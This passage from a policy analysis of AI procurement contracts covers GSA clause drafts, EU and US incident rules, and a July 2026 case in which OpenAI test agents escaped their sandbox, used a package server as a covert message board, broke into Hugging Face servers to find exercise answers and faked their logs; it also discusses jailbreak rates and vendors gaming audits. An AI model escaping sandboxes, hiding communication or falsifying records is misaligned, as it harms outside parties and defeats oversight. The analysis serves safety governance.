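Campaigners objected mainly to what the government might test models for. A presidential order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that follow the unbiased AI principles. In the March draft, these principles required models to be truthful about facts and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two digital-rights groups, were among those who signed a joint letter calling the principles a key concern. GSA has since cut most of the language and asks contractors to make "reasonable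 efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University, responded with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

The right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" survived, though. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant, and worried that officials could use it to reject vendors whose models produced content they disliked. Her complaint applies to any indicator in a withdrawal trigger. If two competent testers could disagree about whether an answer counts, the party that decides controls the trigger.

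### Suspension at any time

The March and June drafts let the government suspend a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", while the October version lets it do so "at any time".

Few rights let a party act faster than this one. An official who sees an agent paying the wrong people can stop it on suspicion, without waiting for a weekly sample or persuading an arbitrator. Hart and Moore's problem of proof mostly disappears, because the government needs no grounds. If the insurer had such a right, it could suspend its claims agent before the auditor found a fifth bad task.

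But the official may also do nothing. Australia could have stopped Robodebt at any time, as could Michigan with MiDAS and New York with its chatbot. These governments had the power to suspend without needing a contractual right, but nothing required anybody to use that power at a given point. A right to suspend at will does not add such a requirement. It also gives an agency no particular reason to measure the model's behaviour, since no result would oblige anybody to act.

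The newer wording also sets no condition for restarting the model. The older wording implied that something had to improve first, although the government alone judged whether it had. Now an official under pressure to clear a backlog can restore the model the next morning with the fault still in it. A vendor, on the other hand, might repair the fault within a day and still have no way to get its model back into service.

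A vendor therefore has its own reasons to prefer a trigger. A customer that can suspend without a ground can threaten to do so to get a lower price or different answers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the October clause was a clear improvement, but still saw "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor. He was concerned about the broad wording on accuracy and objectivity, and the right to suspend at any time adds to that concern. A contractor whose model correctly contradicted the president, as the America.gov chatbot did, would have little to cite in its defence. If the trigger were based on audited errors, the audit would at least show whether the errors existed.

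The March draft also left open whether an agency would keep paying for a suspended model. If the fee continues, an agency that suspends pays for both the idle model and the staff who replace it. If the fee stops at once, the vendor has a strong reason to dispute every suspension. The parties could agree to stop the fee when an agreed threshold is crossed, but continue it when the agency suspends for its own reasons.

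A customer can have both kinds of term. The insurer could keep a right to suspend the agent at any time, which would cover failures nobody foresaw, and also accept a duty to suspend it if it reaches five bad tasks in 400.

### The seven-day notice

A customer can make little use of its right to suspend if it does not know the model has changed. All three versions require the contractor to report certain changes within seven calendar days of identifying them, including changes that materially increase biased output, weaken safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or make the model perform worse or answer less truthfully. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any harmful effects the contractor found. Zava would copy this term into private contracts, because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same.

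The seven days run from the moment the contractor identifies the problem. Suppose the developer updates the insurer's agent on 1 March, and on 10 April the vendor notices that the agent now ignores a payment limit. The insurer will hear about it by 17 April, 47 days after the update. If the vendor never checks, the deadline never starts. The term would be much stronger with a duty to test the model within a few days of each update.

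It also covers only changes. The contractor has nothing to report under this paragraph if an unchanged model misbehaves because users have found a new way to manipulate it or the agency has given it a new kind of work. Other deadlines in the clause start from different events.

| What the contractor must report | Deadline | Version |
|---|---|---|
| A planned change of model or supplier | 30 days beforehand | March and June |
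| A security incident | 72 hours after discovering it | March and June |
| A material violation of the clause | 72 hours | October |
| A change that weakens safeguards or performance | 7 days after identifying it | All three |
| Retirement of a model by another company | 5 business days after receiving that company's notice | October |

The difference between 72 hours to report a security incident and seven days to report a weakened safeguard is hard to justify for an agent that can move money or delete records, because a stolen password and a missing guardrail can lead to the same loss. In the March draft, the contractor also had to send daily updates after a security incident until it resolved the matter, but it owed the government nothing further after reporting a weakened safeguard. Most importantly, no version of the seven-day notice requires anyone to suspend the model. Private parties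 could easily add that requirement, for example by agreeing to keep an agent off live accounts from the time such a notice arrives until the customer has repeated its own tests.

Contractors that build on somebody else's model objected to this arrangement. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wrote in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that these contractors often learn of a change only if the developer publishes release notes, and that they cannot compel the developer to warn them. It asked GSA to require notice only of changes that the contractor knew about or could reasonably have discovered.

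The Coalition has a good case against the 30-day notice of planned changes, since an integrator cannot give a month's warning of an update it hears about on the day it happens. Its case against the seven-day notice is weaker, because that deadline starts only when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor that is unaware of a change is not yet in breach. An integrator can also discover many changes without the developer's help by running the same few hundred tasks through its product every week.

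### Ending the contract

The parties also need terms for the case where a suspended model is never restored. The March draft made the contractor liable for "reasonable decommissioning costs" if the agency terminated for cause over the unbiased AI principles. It set no upper limit and gave the contractor no chance to fix the problem first. It also did not define the costs, which might have covered anything from a few days of deleting accounts to a year of extra caseworkers.

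The ground was also oddly narrow, covering only systems that were untruthful or partisan. Under this paragraph, the contractor could have had to pay for removing a chatbot with a political slant, but not an agent whose only fault was deleting case files. A buyer worried about safety would want nearly the opposite.

In the June draft, the contractor would owe these costs only if it had received specific written notice of the breach and then failed to fix it. Crowell & Moring thought this was meaningfully fairer to contractors, but ACT still asked for a "defined, reasonable cure period". Will's account of the October version describes termination for cause but does not mention notice or a cure period.

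A cure period need not make the public less safe if it delays only termination. The agency can suspend the model at once and give the contractor 30 days to repair it. Contracts that give the customer no right to suspend are dangerous because the faulty model may stay in use during those 30 days.

The cap on the contractor's costs also changed. The June version let the contracting officer set it as a percentage of the contract's value, according to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026). The October version fixes it at 25% of the affected task or delivery order, which is an individual purchase an agency makes under a larger contract. If removing the model from a $2 million order costs $800,000, the contractor owes at most $500,000 and the agency bears the other $300,000.

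Contractors can price a known maximum liability, and unlimited liability might have kept smaller firms out. But the price of a model is a poor measure of how much an agency depends on it. A department might spend $100,000 a year on an agent and use it to replace 20 clerks. The contractor's liability would stop at $25,000, which would not pay for rehiring even one clerk, so the department would have a good financial reason to put up with a faulty model. An agency should probably estimate the removal costs before signing, and either negotiate a higher cap or keep enough staff to do the work by hand.

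Termination also destroys material that either side may need later. The October version requires the contractor to delete government data and custom developments when the contract ends, including fine-tuned model weights, backups and copies, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An agency that changes its mind cannot simply reactivate its customised model. It may also lose the logs that would show whether the termination was justified. The March draft required contractors to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data, but ordinary misbehaviour need not be a security incident. An agency that terminates over bad behaviour should order the contractor to preserve the records first. The Coalition objected to the deletion rule partly because a contractor facing a lawsuit may have a legal duty to keep the data.

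The agency can at least take its own data with it. All of GSA's drafts required contractors to let agencies export their data in a format that another service could read. Without that requirement, the fallback may have no case files to work from. The Coalition objected in particular to the ban on charging extra for exports.

### When the vendor wants to stop

The March draft would also have restricted the vendor's power to withdraw a model. It required contractors to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract, and it barred the system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies".

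These terms conflict with most of the measures that O'Brien and colleagues want developers to have ready. Suppose a developer discovers that its model can help a novice attack a power station. It might filter such answers, block the accounts of users who ask for them, or take the model offline. The government could have objected to the filter as a refusal based on a discretionary policy, and to the other two measures as breaches of an irrevocable licence. The developer's standard terms might have allowed all three, but the clause overrode those terms where they conflicted with it.

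Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) warned of tension between the government's proposed uses and standard safety controls. It also examined an exception in the draft that meant nobody had to retrain a model or alter its weights. The exception suggests that GSA wanted to remove refusals that a company adds while the model is running, with filters, for example, but would have tolerated refusals that the model learned in training. Gibson Dunn thought the distinction might be small in practice. It would also have been a problem for safety, because a developer can add a filter in hours but usually needs much longer to retrain a model.

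Despite the word "irrevocable", the draft left some room for withdrawal and negotiation. Under another paragraph, a contractor that discontinued or replaced a model was to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days with the successor first. An agency and a contractor could also agree to revise the licence and the ban on refusals for a particular order, so a vendor with enough bargaining power could have negotiated the return of its safety controls. The draft gave no such permission for the paragraph on testing and suspension, so an agency had no express right to replace the vague right to suspend with proper thresholds.

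The government has a serious argument that a vendor should not be able to switch off a model over a political disagreement. An agency may rely on that model to dispatch ambulances, and voters did not choose the vendor to decide what their government may do. But "discretionary policies" covers a vendor's emergency safety measures as well as its politics. A better clause would list the safety events that allow the vendor to restrict the model, and require it to warn the agency and help it move to a fallback.

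In June, GSA abandoned the broad licence, which had caused much discussion, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause* (2026). Crowell & Moring reports that the June draft limited the government to the purposes set out in its contract and to the model's commercially available features. So if the commercial product refuses a request, the government would struggle to argue that it had bought a version that complies. It is less clear what happened to the explicit ban on refusals, because neither Crowell & Moring's comparison of the drafts nor Will's report on the October version mentions it.

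The October version of the GSA's AI contract clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms, including click-through terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A vendor that wants to be sure it has the right to stop a dangerous model should therefore write that right into the negotiated order.

Private contracts can divide this power more evenly. The Society for Computers & Law drafted its two circuit breakers, one for each side, as alternatives, but a contract could include both. Either side could then stop the model, and both would have to agree to restart it. The supplier's version needs care, because it gives the supplier much the same freedom that GSA now has as a customer. The Australian government's template separates its circuit breaker from its breach terms, so a party can stop the system without first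 deciding whether anyone has broken the contract.

### Contractors that do not control the model

The sharpest industry complaint was that GSA would hold the wrong company responsible. Palantir, which sells a platform on which customers run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to make a platform provider answer for every aspect of a third party's AI system. It urged GSA to withdraw the whole rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia had the reverse concern, that the rule would put duties on publishers of open models who may never see any government data.

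Under the June draft, a contractor could show diligence either by passing the relevant duties down to the companies that develop, host and adapt the model, or by getting a signed statement from each company that it had met those duties. The Coalition replied that neither was practical because the big developers sell on standard terms and do not sign individual statements for each customer's customer. It asked GSA to accept published security certificates instead and to protect contractors from liability when a developer refuses to cooperate.

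This is a real difficulty, but the Coalition's remedy would leave the government without a commitment it could enforce, because a security certificate does not oblige a developer to suspend a model or restore an earlier version. The Coalition also made a better proposal, that GSA should negotiate terms with the frontier developers itself and publish a list of those that accept them. The commitment would then come from the company that can carry it out, and a federal buyer has far more influence over a large developer than an integrator with one small order does.

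GSA conceded some points to the contractors. The October version requires contractors to use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors, and the duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw "many improvements" but said several areas could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

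A contractor's control is clearly limited when a developer retires a model for ordinary commercial reasons. The October version calls for contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide access to the successor while the old model still works, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. When another company controls the retirement, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and do its best to provide the successor once it is available. Zava points out that a customer needs its own tests ready when the overlap begins, or it will spend that time writing them.

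Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Customers had 61 days to move to another model. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals dashboard and interface, which customers used to test models, to shut down on 30 November as well. A company that relied on those tools to test a new model would also have had to find new tools.

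Retirement dates also matter to a customer that has never had a problem with its model. If the insurer plans to roll back a faulty update, it can do so only until the developer retires the earlier version. The contract should therefore name a fallback that will still exist when the insurer needs it, and require the vendor to propose another as soon as it learns of a retirement date.

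## Incident thresholds in law and in developers' own policies

A customer that wants a withdrawal trigger can take the threshold from existing law or from a developer's own policy. The European Union, California and New York have each defined the AI incidents that a company must report, and the large developers have published policies on when they will hold a model back. Using one of these definitions saves negotiation, and if it comes from a statute, regulators and courts will gradually settle what it means.

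Most of these definitions, however, set out when a company must report an incident. Several of the thresholds are too high for withdrawal, because they are met only after someone has been harmed. Others may be too low, because an unnecessary withdrawal is more disruptive than an unnecessary report. A company that reports an incident unnecessarily loses some of its lawyers' time, but a hospital that unnecessarily suspends the model that sorts its referrals may have to find staff to read them all that night.

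### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess welfare claims. Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts such a system on the market, usually the vendor, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, usually the customer.

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

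- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the first report may be incomplete, so a provider cannot delay it because an investigation is unfinished.

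The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning to authorities about harmful patterns as one purpose of reporting. That warning may help other customers, but it comes after the first customer's system has failed. Suppose the insurer's agent wrongly rejects 300 claims, without causing any deaths or disrupting critical infrastructure. This might count as a breach of fundamental rights if the agent rejected people of one ethnic group more often, or as serious harm to property if the sums were large. The two sides could argue about either for months. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised this.

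The insurer's agent may not be a high-risk system. The Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not mention claims handling. If the insurer wants to use the definition, its contract should therefore state that the definition applies even if the Act does not cover the agent.

The contract should also specify which version of the Act it refers to, because the EU has already changed the timetable. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. It postponed the rules for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk systems embedded in products to 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Until those dates, the reporting duty for high-risk systems has little practical effect. Copies of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* that give its starting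 date as 2 August 2026 can mislead readers.

### Who can order a stop in Europe

The AI Act also provides for withdrawal where there has been no serious incident. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider that its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The duty is strict, but the provider chooses the remedy and will nearly always prefer a correction.

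Article 26 of the Act requires the customer, as deployer, to warn the vendor and the authorities and suspend use if it has reason to consider that using a high-risk system according to its instructions may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This is the Act's closest equivalent to the insurer's clause, but it makes suspension mandatory and offers no milder option. It sets no numerical threshold, so a head of claims who doesn't want to suspend use can argue that four bad tasks in 400 gave no reason for concern, and could perhaps argue the same about 40.

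National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules, can order a withdrawal or recall under Article 79 of the EU AI Act if they find that a risky system does not comply with the Act. They can set a deadline of up to 15 working days. That is a long time to leave an agent with access to bank accounts running, so a customer should regard an official order as a last resort.

The Act gives the European Commission similar power over general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build other products. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall such a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Tech Jacks Solutions,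 the Omnibus did not postpone that date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. The deadlines match those for high-risk systems, with an added five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. Signatories also commit to keep offering a model only if its systemic risks (large-scale risks to public health, safety or society) are acceptable, and otherwise to restrict, withdraw or recall it "as necessary". Each developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. A customer could ask to see these criteria, and its contract could require the developer to notify it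 within a day of deciding that a model no longer meets them.

Until a provider has informed the authorities of an incident, it may not alter a high-risk system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Quick retraining might break this rule. Suspending the system leaves the faulty version intact, which is another reason to suspend it before repairing it.

### California and New York

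The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It has been in force since 1 January 2026. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four kinds of event:

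1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

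A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Knight Capital's $440 million loss would not meet this threshold.

The definition does not require anyone to switch a model off. California's legislature passed an earlier, stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to maintain a kill switch and undergo yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and its successor left out both requirements, as Mission Local reported.

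The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's RAISE Act with the laws of California and Illinois, all of which concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Act allows only 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law relies on disclosure.

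A contract could suspend a model whenever its developer files an incident report about it under any of these reporting duties. A court can easily check whether a report was filed, so the trigger would be verifiable in Hart and Moore's sense. But the developer decides whether an event is reportable, and if each report also loses it customers, it will interpret the definitions as narrowly as it can. A duty to send the customer a copy of each report, like GSA's seven-day notice, would probably produce more information than an automatic suspension, and the customer could then decide whether to suspend the model.

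### What the developers have promised

Developers' own policies deal mainly with the decision to release a model, though they ought to be a better source of stopping conditions than the law, because a developer can switch off its own model without proving anything to a court. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous skill above which a model needs stronger safeguards.

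Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 made an unusually clear commitment about models already in use. If a model turned out to need stronger safeguards and the company could not provide adequate interim ones, it would "de-deploy the model" and substitute a less capable one. The chief executive and a designated officer decided whether interim safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gave the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversaw both. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year required a governance body to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk was acceptable, before general release.

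All three conditions depend on a model's capabilities, but a customer usually worries about what its model has done. The insurer's agent could raid accounts every week without being skilled enough to concern Anthropic's chief executive.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A contract that refers to a developer's policy "as amended from time to time" lets the developer change the threshold. Copying the policy's wording and date into the trigger schedule would be safer.

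Some pauses have nevertheless happened. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that its forthcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had better security controls. No customers were using Astra yet, so the pause delayed OpenAI's work without interrupting anyone's service.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains the most precise stopping rule from any of the three companies, and the rule is based on a model's behaviour. It describes changes the company made after its agents broke into another firm's systems. Software monitors now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, responders "are expected to pause the relevant activity" unless they can establish within 30 minutes that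 the alert is a false positive. The people on duty decide whether to pause, but the company eventually wants shutdown for severe problems to be fully automatic.

This rule stops a model unless someone shows that it is not misbehaving, while most rules let a model keep running until someone shows that it is. The wording "expected to" is weaker than "must", and the rule covers OpenAI's own activity, so customers cannot invoke it, though they could copy it almost word for word into a contract.

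The table sets out the ten provisions that a contract might borrow from.

| Provision | Condition | Result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Report | Provider |
| AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Serious incident with a very capable general-purpose model | Report | Developer |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Report | Developer |
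| RAISE Act | Safety incident | Report | Developer |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall | Provider |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Reason to think a high-risk system endangers people | Suspend | Customer |
| AI Act, Article 79 | Official finding that a risky system breaks the Act | Correct, withdraw or recall | National authority |
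| AI Act, Article 93 | Action is necessary and appropriate | Restrict, withdraw or recall | Commission |
| Code of practice | Risk fails the developer's own criteria | Restrict, withdraw or recall | Developer |
| OpenAI's alert rule | Severe alert not cleared in 30 minutes | Pause | Staff on duty |

Six of the ten rules can lead to a model being taken out of service. Only Article 26 and OpenAI's alert rule call for a stop without offering repair or restriction as an alternative, and Article 26 will have little effect before December 2027. None of the six specifies how much misbehaviour triggers action. OpenAI's rule allows staff to delay for no more than 30 minutes, but the company still has to define a severe alert.

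### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were working on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. It had put them in an isolated computer environment (a sandbox) with access to an internal server for software packages. The agents found flaws in that server and used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. They then looked for the answers to the exercises at Hugging Face.

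A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers but which in this case was running without its usual protections.

OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to see when the company could have stopped the agents and when it did.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or damage | OpenAI's response |
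|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents using the package server as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that someone has taken over the package server | Server taken offline and agents' credentials revoked; tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and download four private code repositories | None |
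| 19–20 July | A new alert; OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | ExploitGym stopped, then blocked |
| 23 July | – | All work with the prototype's model family reported shut down; weights locked |
| 25 July | – | All training and use of the prototype and its derivatives stopped |
| 29 July | Another copy from the same family found | Copy shut down |

The decision on 27 June, 14 days before the break-in began, is the most instructive. Staff correctly traced the alert to agents that had set up their own communication channel. They apparently had the authority to act, but no rule required them to. If the 30-minute rule had existed and OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, they would have had to pause the run, because the alert was not a false positive.

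OpenAI believes that its present system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company did not run such monitors on these tests. Its estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour. A customer would learn more from how the monitor performs on an incident that OpenAI has not studied.

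Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the prototype, yet nine days passed between linking the agents to the break-in and shutting down the last known copy. That copy turned up six days after OpenAI's staff had reported everything closed. A developer that promises to disable a model "immediately" needs an accurate list of the places where it runs.

### Which thresholds the break-in met

OpenAI withdrew the research prototype, which it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" (OpenAI, 2026), but the prototype had no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale. OpenAI would presumably defend this by saying that customers get a different configuration. In tests after the incident, its agents tried to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. That is a good reason not to recall a product because of a test with reduced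 safeguards. It also makes a trigger based on the behaviour of "the model" ambiguous, so the schedule should specify whether evidence from such tests counts.

In Europe, the rules for high-risk systems were not yet in effect, and the Commission could not use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models until August. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it probably doesn't cover the prototype. That exemption is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. If the code of practice covers tests of a released model, OpenAI would have had to report by about 25 July under the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, and KQED reports that the company told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. Neither statement mentions the AI Office.

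California received no mandatory report either. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, Mission Local reported. According to KQED, this was because nobody was killed or injured and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluations OpenAI was running.

The second reason is less convincing than the first. The exclusion is part of the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, and covers only evaluations designed to elicit that deception. ExploitGym tests whether a model can hack. According to an independent report by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, the agents also faked parts of their activity logs, which nobody had asked them to do. This was arguably deception outside a test of deception, and about 700 agents attacking a company together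 arguably showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow's office evidently disagreed, and the word "materially" is vague enough to allow that. But if a state agency can depart from a plain reading of the statute on the most public AI incident of the year, an insurer and its vendor could easily disagree about a smaller one.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that bill. It has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

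The public learned of the break-in because two companies chose to disclose it. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to the police before it knew who the intruder was, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The independent investigation also depended on OpenAI's consent. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards or its response had been adequate. A customer disputing a withdrawal trigger would need those questions answered.

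### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

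OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards. The complaint and OpenAI's technical report also differ on how the company found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. According to the technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face because of its own alert on 19 July, although it already knew that Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion.

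No court has yet tested these allegations. Even if Bonta wins, the case shows how slowly general law controls a model. He filed four months after the break-in, long after OpenAI had shut down the prototype. A court order could still restrict how the company tests its next models, which none of the reporting laws would do.

The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A contract clause that suspended a model after any "loss of control" could have been triggered dozens of times if the parties used the phrase as OpenAI did in that admission. Under SB 53's definition, which requires a death or an injury, the same clause might never have been triggered.

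## Choosing misbehaviour that can be measured

The parties can avoid most of the argument over a phrase like "loss of control" by counting something narrower. A good indicator gives nearly the same number whoever checks the records, rises when the customer is worse off, and is hard for the vendor or the model to lower without behaving better. Few indicators do well on all three criteria, so a contract usually needs several.

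The candidates fall into four kinds, which differ mainly in what somebody counts.

| Kind | Unit | Example at the insurer | Who labels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task errors | A completed task | The agent rejects a valid claim | A claims handler who decides the claim again |
| Safeguard failures | An attempt to get past a safeguard | Hidden text in a claimant's letter makes the agent reveal another customer's file | The tester, or an AI grader |
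| Agent misconduct | A run (one task from start to finish) or a single action | The agent marks a claim as investigated without opening the file | Software that reads the logs, with people checking what it flags |
| Single severe events | The event itself | The agent pays money into an account outside its permissions | A named person or panel |

### Task errors

A task error is a wrong result, whatever caused it. To count errors at the insurer, an experienced claims handler could take a random sample of the agent's finished claims and decide each one again without seeing the agent's decision. The error rate is the share of sampled claims that the agent got wrong. This definition avoids the dispute over denominators that New York's auditors had about the city's chatbot.

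Claims handlers also disagree with each other, and the parties should find out how often before they sign. They might ask two handlers to decide the same 200 claims independently. If the handlers disagree on 16, or 8%, it makes little sense to suspend the agent at an error rate of 5%, because a second human would probably fail the same test. The parties can reduce disagreement by counting only clear errors, such as a payment above the policy's limit. But this excludes decisions that are stingy yet defensible, which may harm claimants more than clear errors do.

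An overall rate can also hide a group that fares much worse. Suppose one claimant in five writes in a second language. If the agent wrongly rejects 6% of their claims and 1% of everyone else's, its overall rate is only 2%. The choice of measure can also change which group seems to fare worse, as happened with Amsterdam's welfare model. The schedule should therefore name one measure, such as the share of each group's claims that are wrongly rejected. The insurer also has to know who belongs to which group, and many companies don't collect that information.

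A vendor can lower the error rate by making the agent pass every difficult claim to a human, which leaves the auditor only easy ones to check. That may even be good behaviour, but it isn't the service the insurer bought. Recording the share of claims the agent passes on would reveal the practice. A vendor that knows which claims the auditor will sample can also have its staff correct them first, so the auditor should draw the sample after the agent has finished the work.

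### Safeguard failures

A safeguard failure occurs when someone gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The attacker may use a jailbreak (a prompt written to get past the model's rules) or hide instructions in a document that the model will read. The natural way to measure these failures is per attempt. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of test results. In those results, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

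A low success rate per attempt can understate the risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt were independent, 50 attempts against a model with a 1.4% break rate would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million messages broke a model's safeguards, while 26% of the 4,508 participants did so at least once. A contract could use either the rate per message or the rate per participant, but it has to specify which.

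Somebody must also judge whether an answer helped the attacker. The cheapest method is to search the answers for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but it works badly. Failure First's *Grader Comparison Report*, an unsigned analysis of about 19,000 results, found that agreement for keyword graders ranged from 25% to 81% depending on the model family. The keyword graders mostly erred by counting subtle refusals as compliance. An AI grader is probably a better choice if people check a sample of its labels. Even then, a plain break rate counts a fact from a school textbook the same as a working recipe, so the parties also need to grade severity.

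A model that refuses everything has a break rate of zero. The insurer would soon notice an agent that declined every claim that included a photograph, but it could easily miss a small rise in needless refusals, so someone should measure those as well. A vendor could also train its model on the test items, so Gray Swan keeps them private.

The customer can manipulate this indicator too. If every successful attack in live use counts, an insurer that regrets buying the agent can trigger withdrawal by asking a few employees to attack it. The contract can prevent this by counting only successes from a fixed set of attacks that the auditor runs after each update.

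### Agent misconduct

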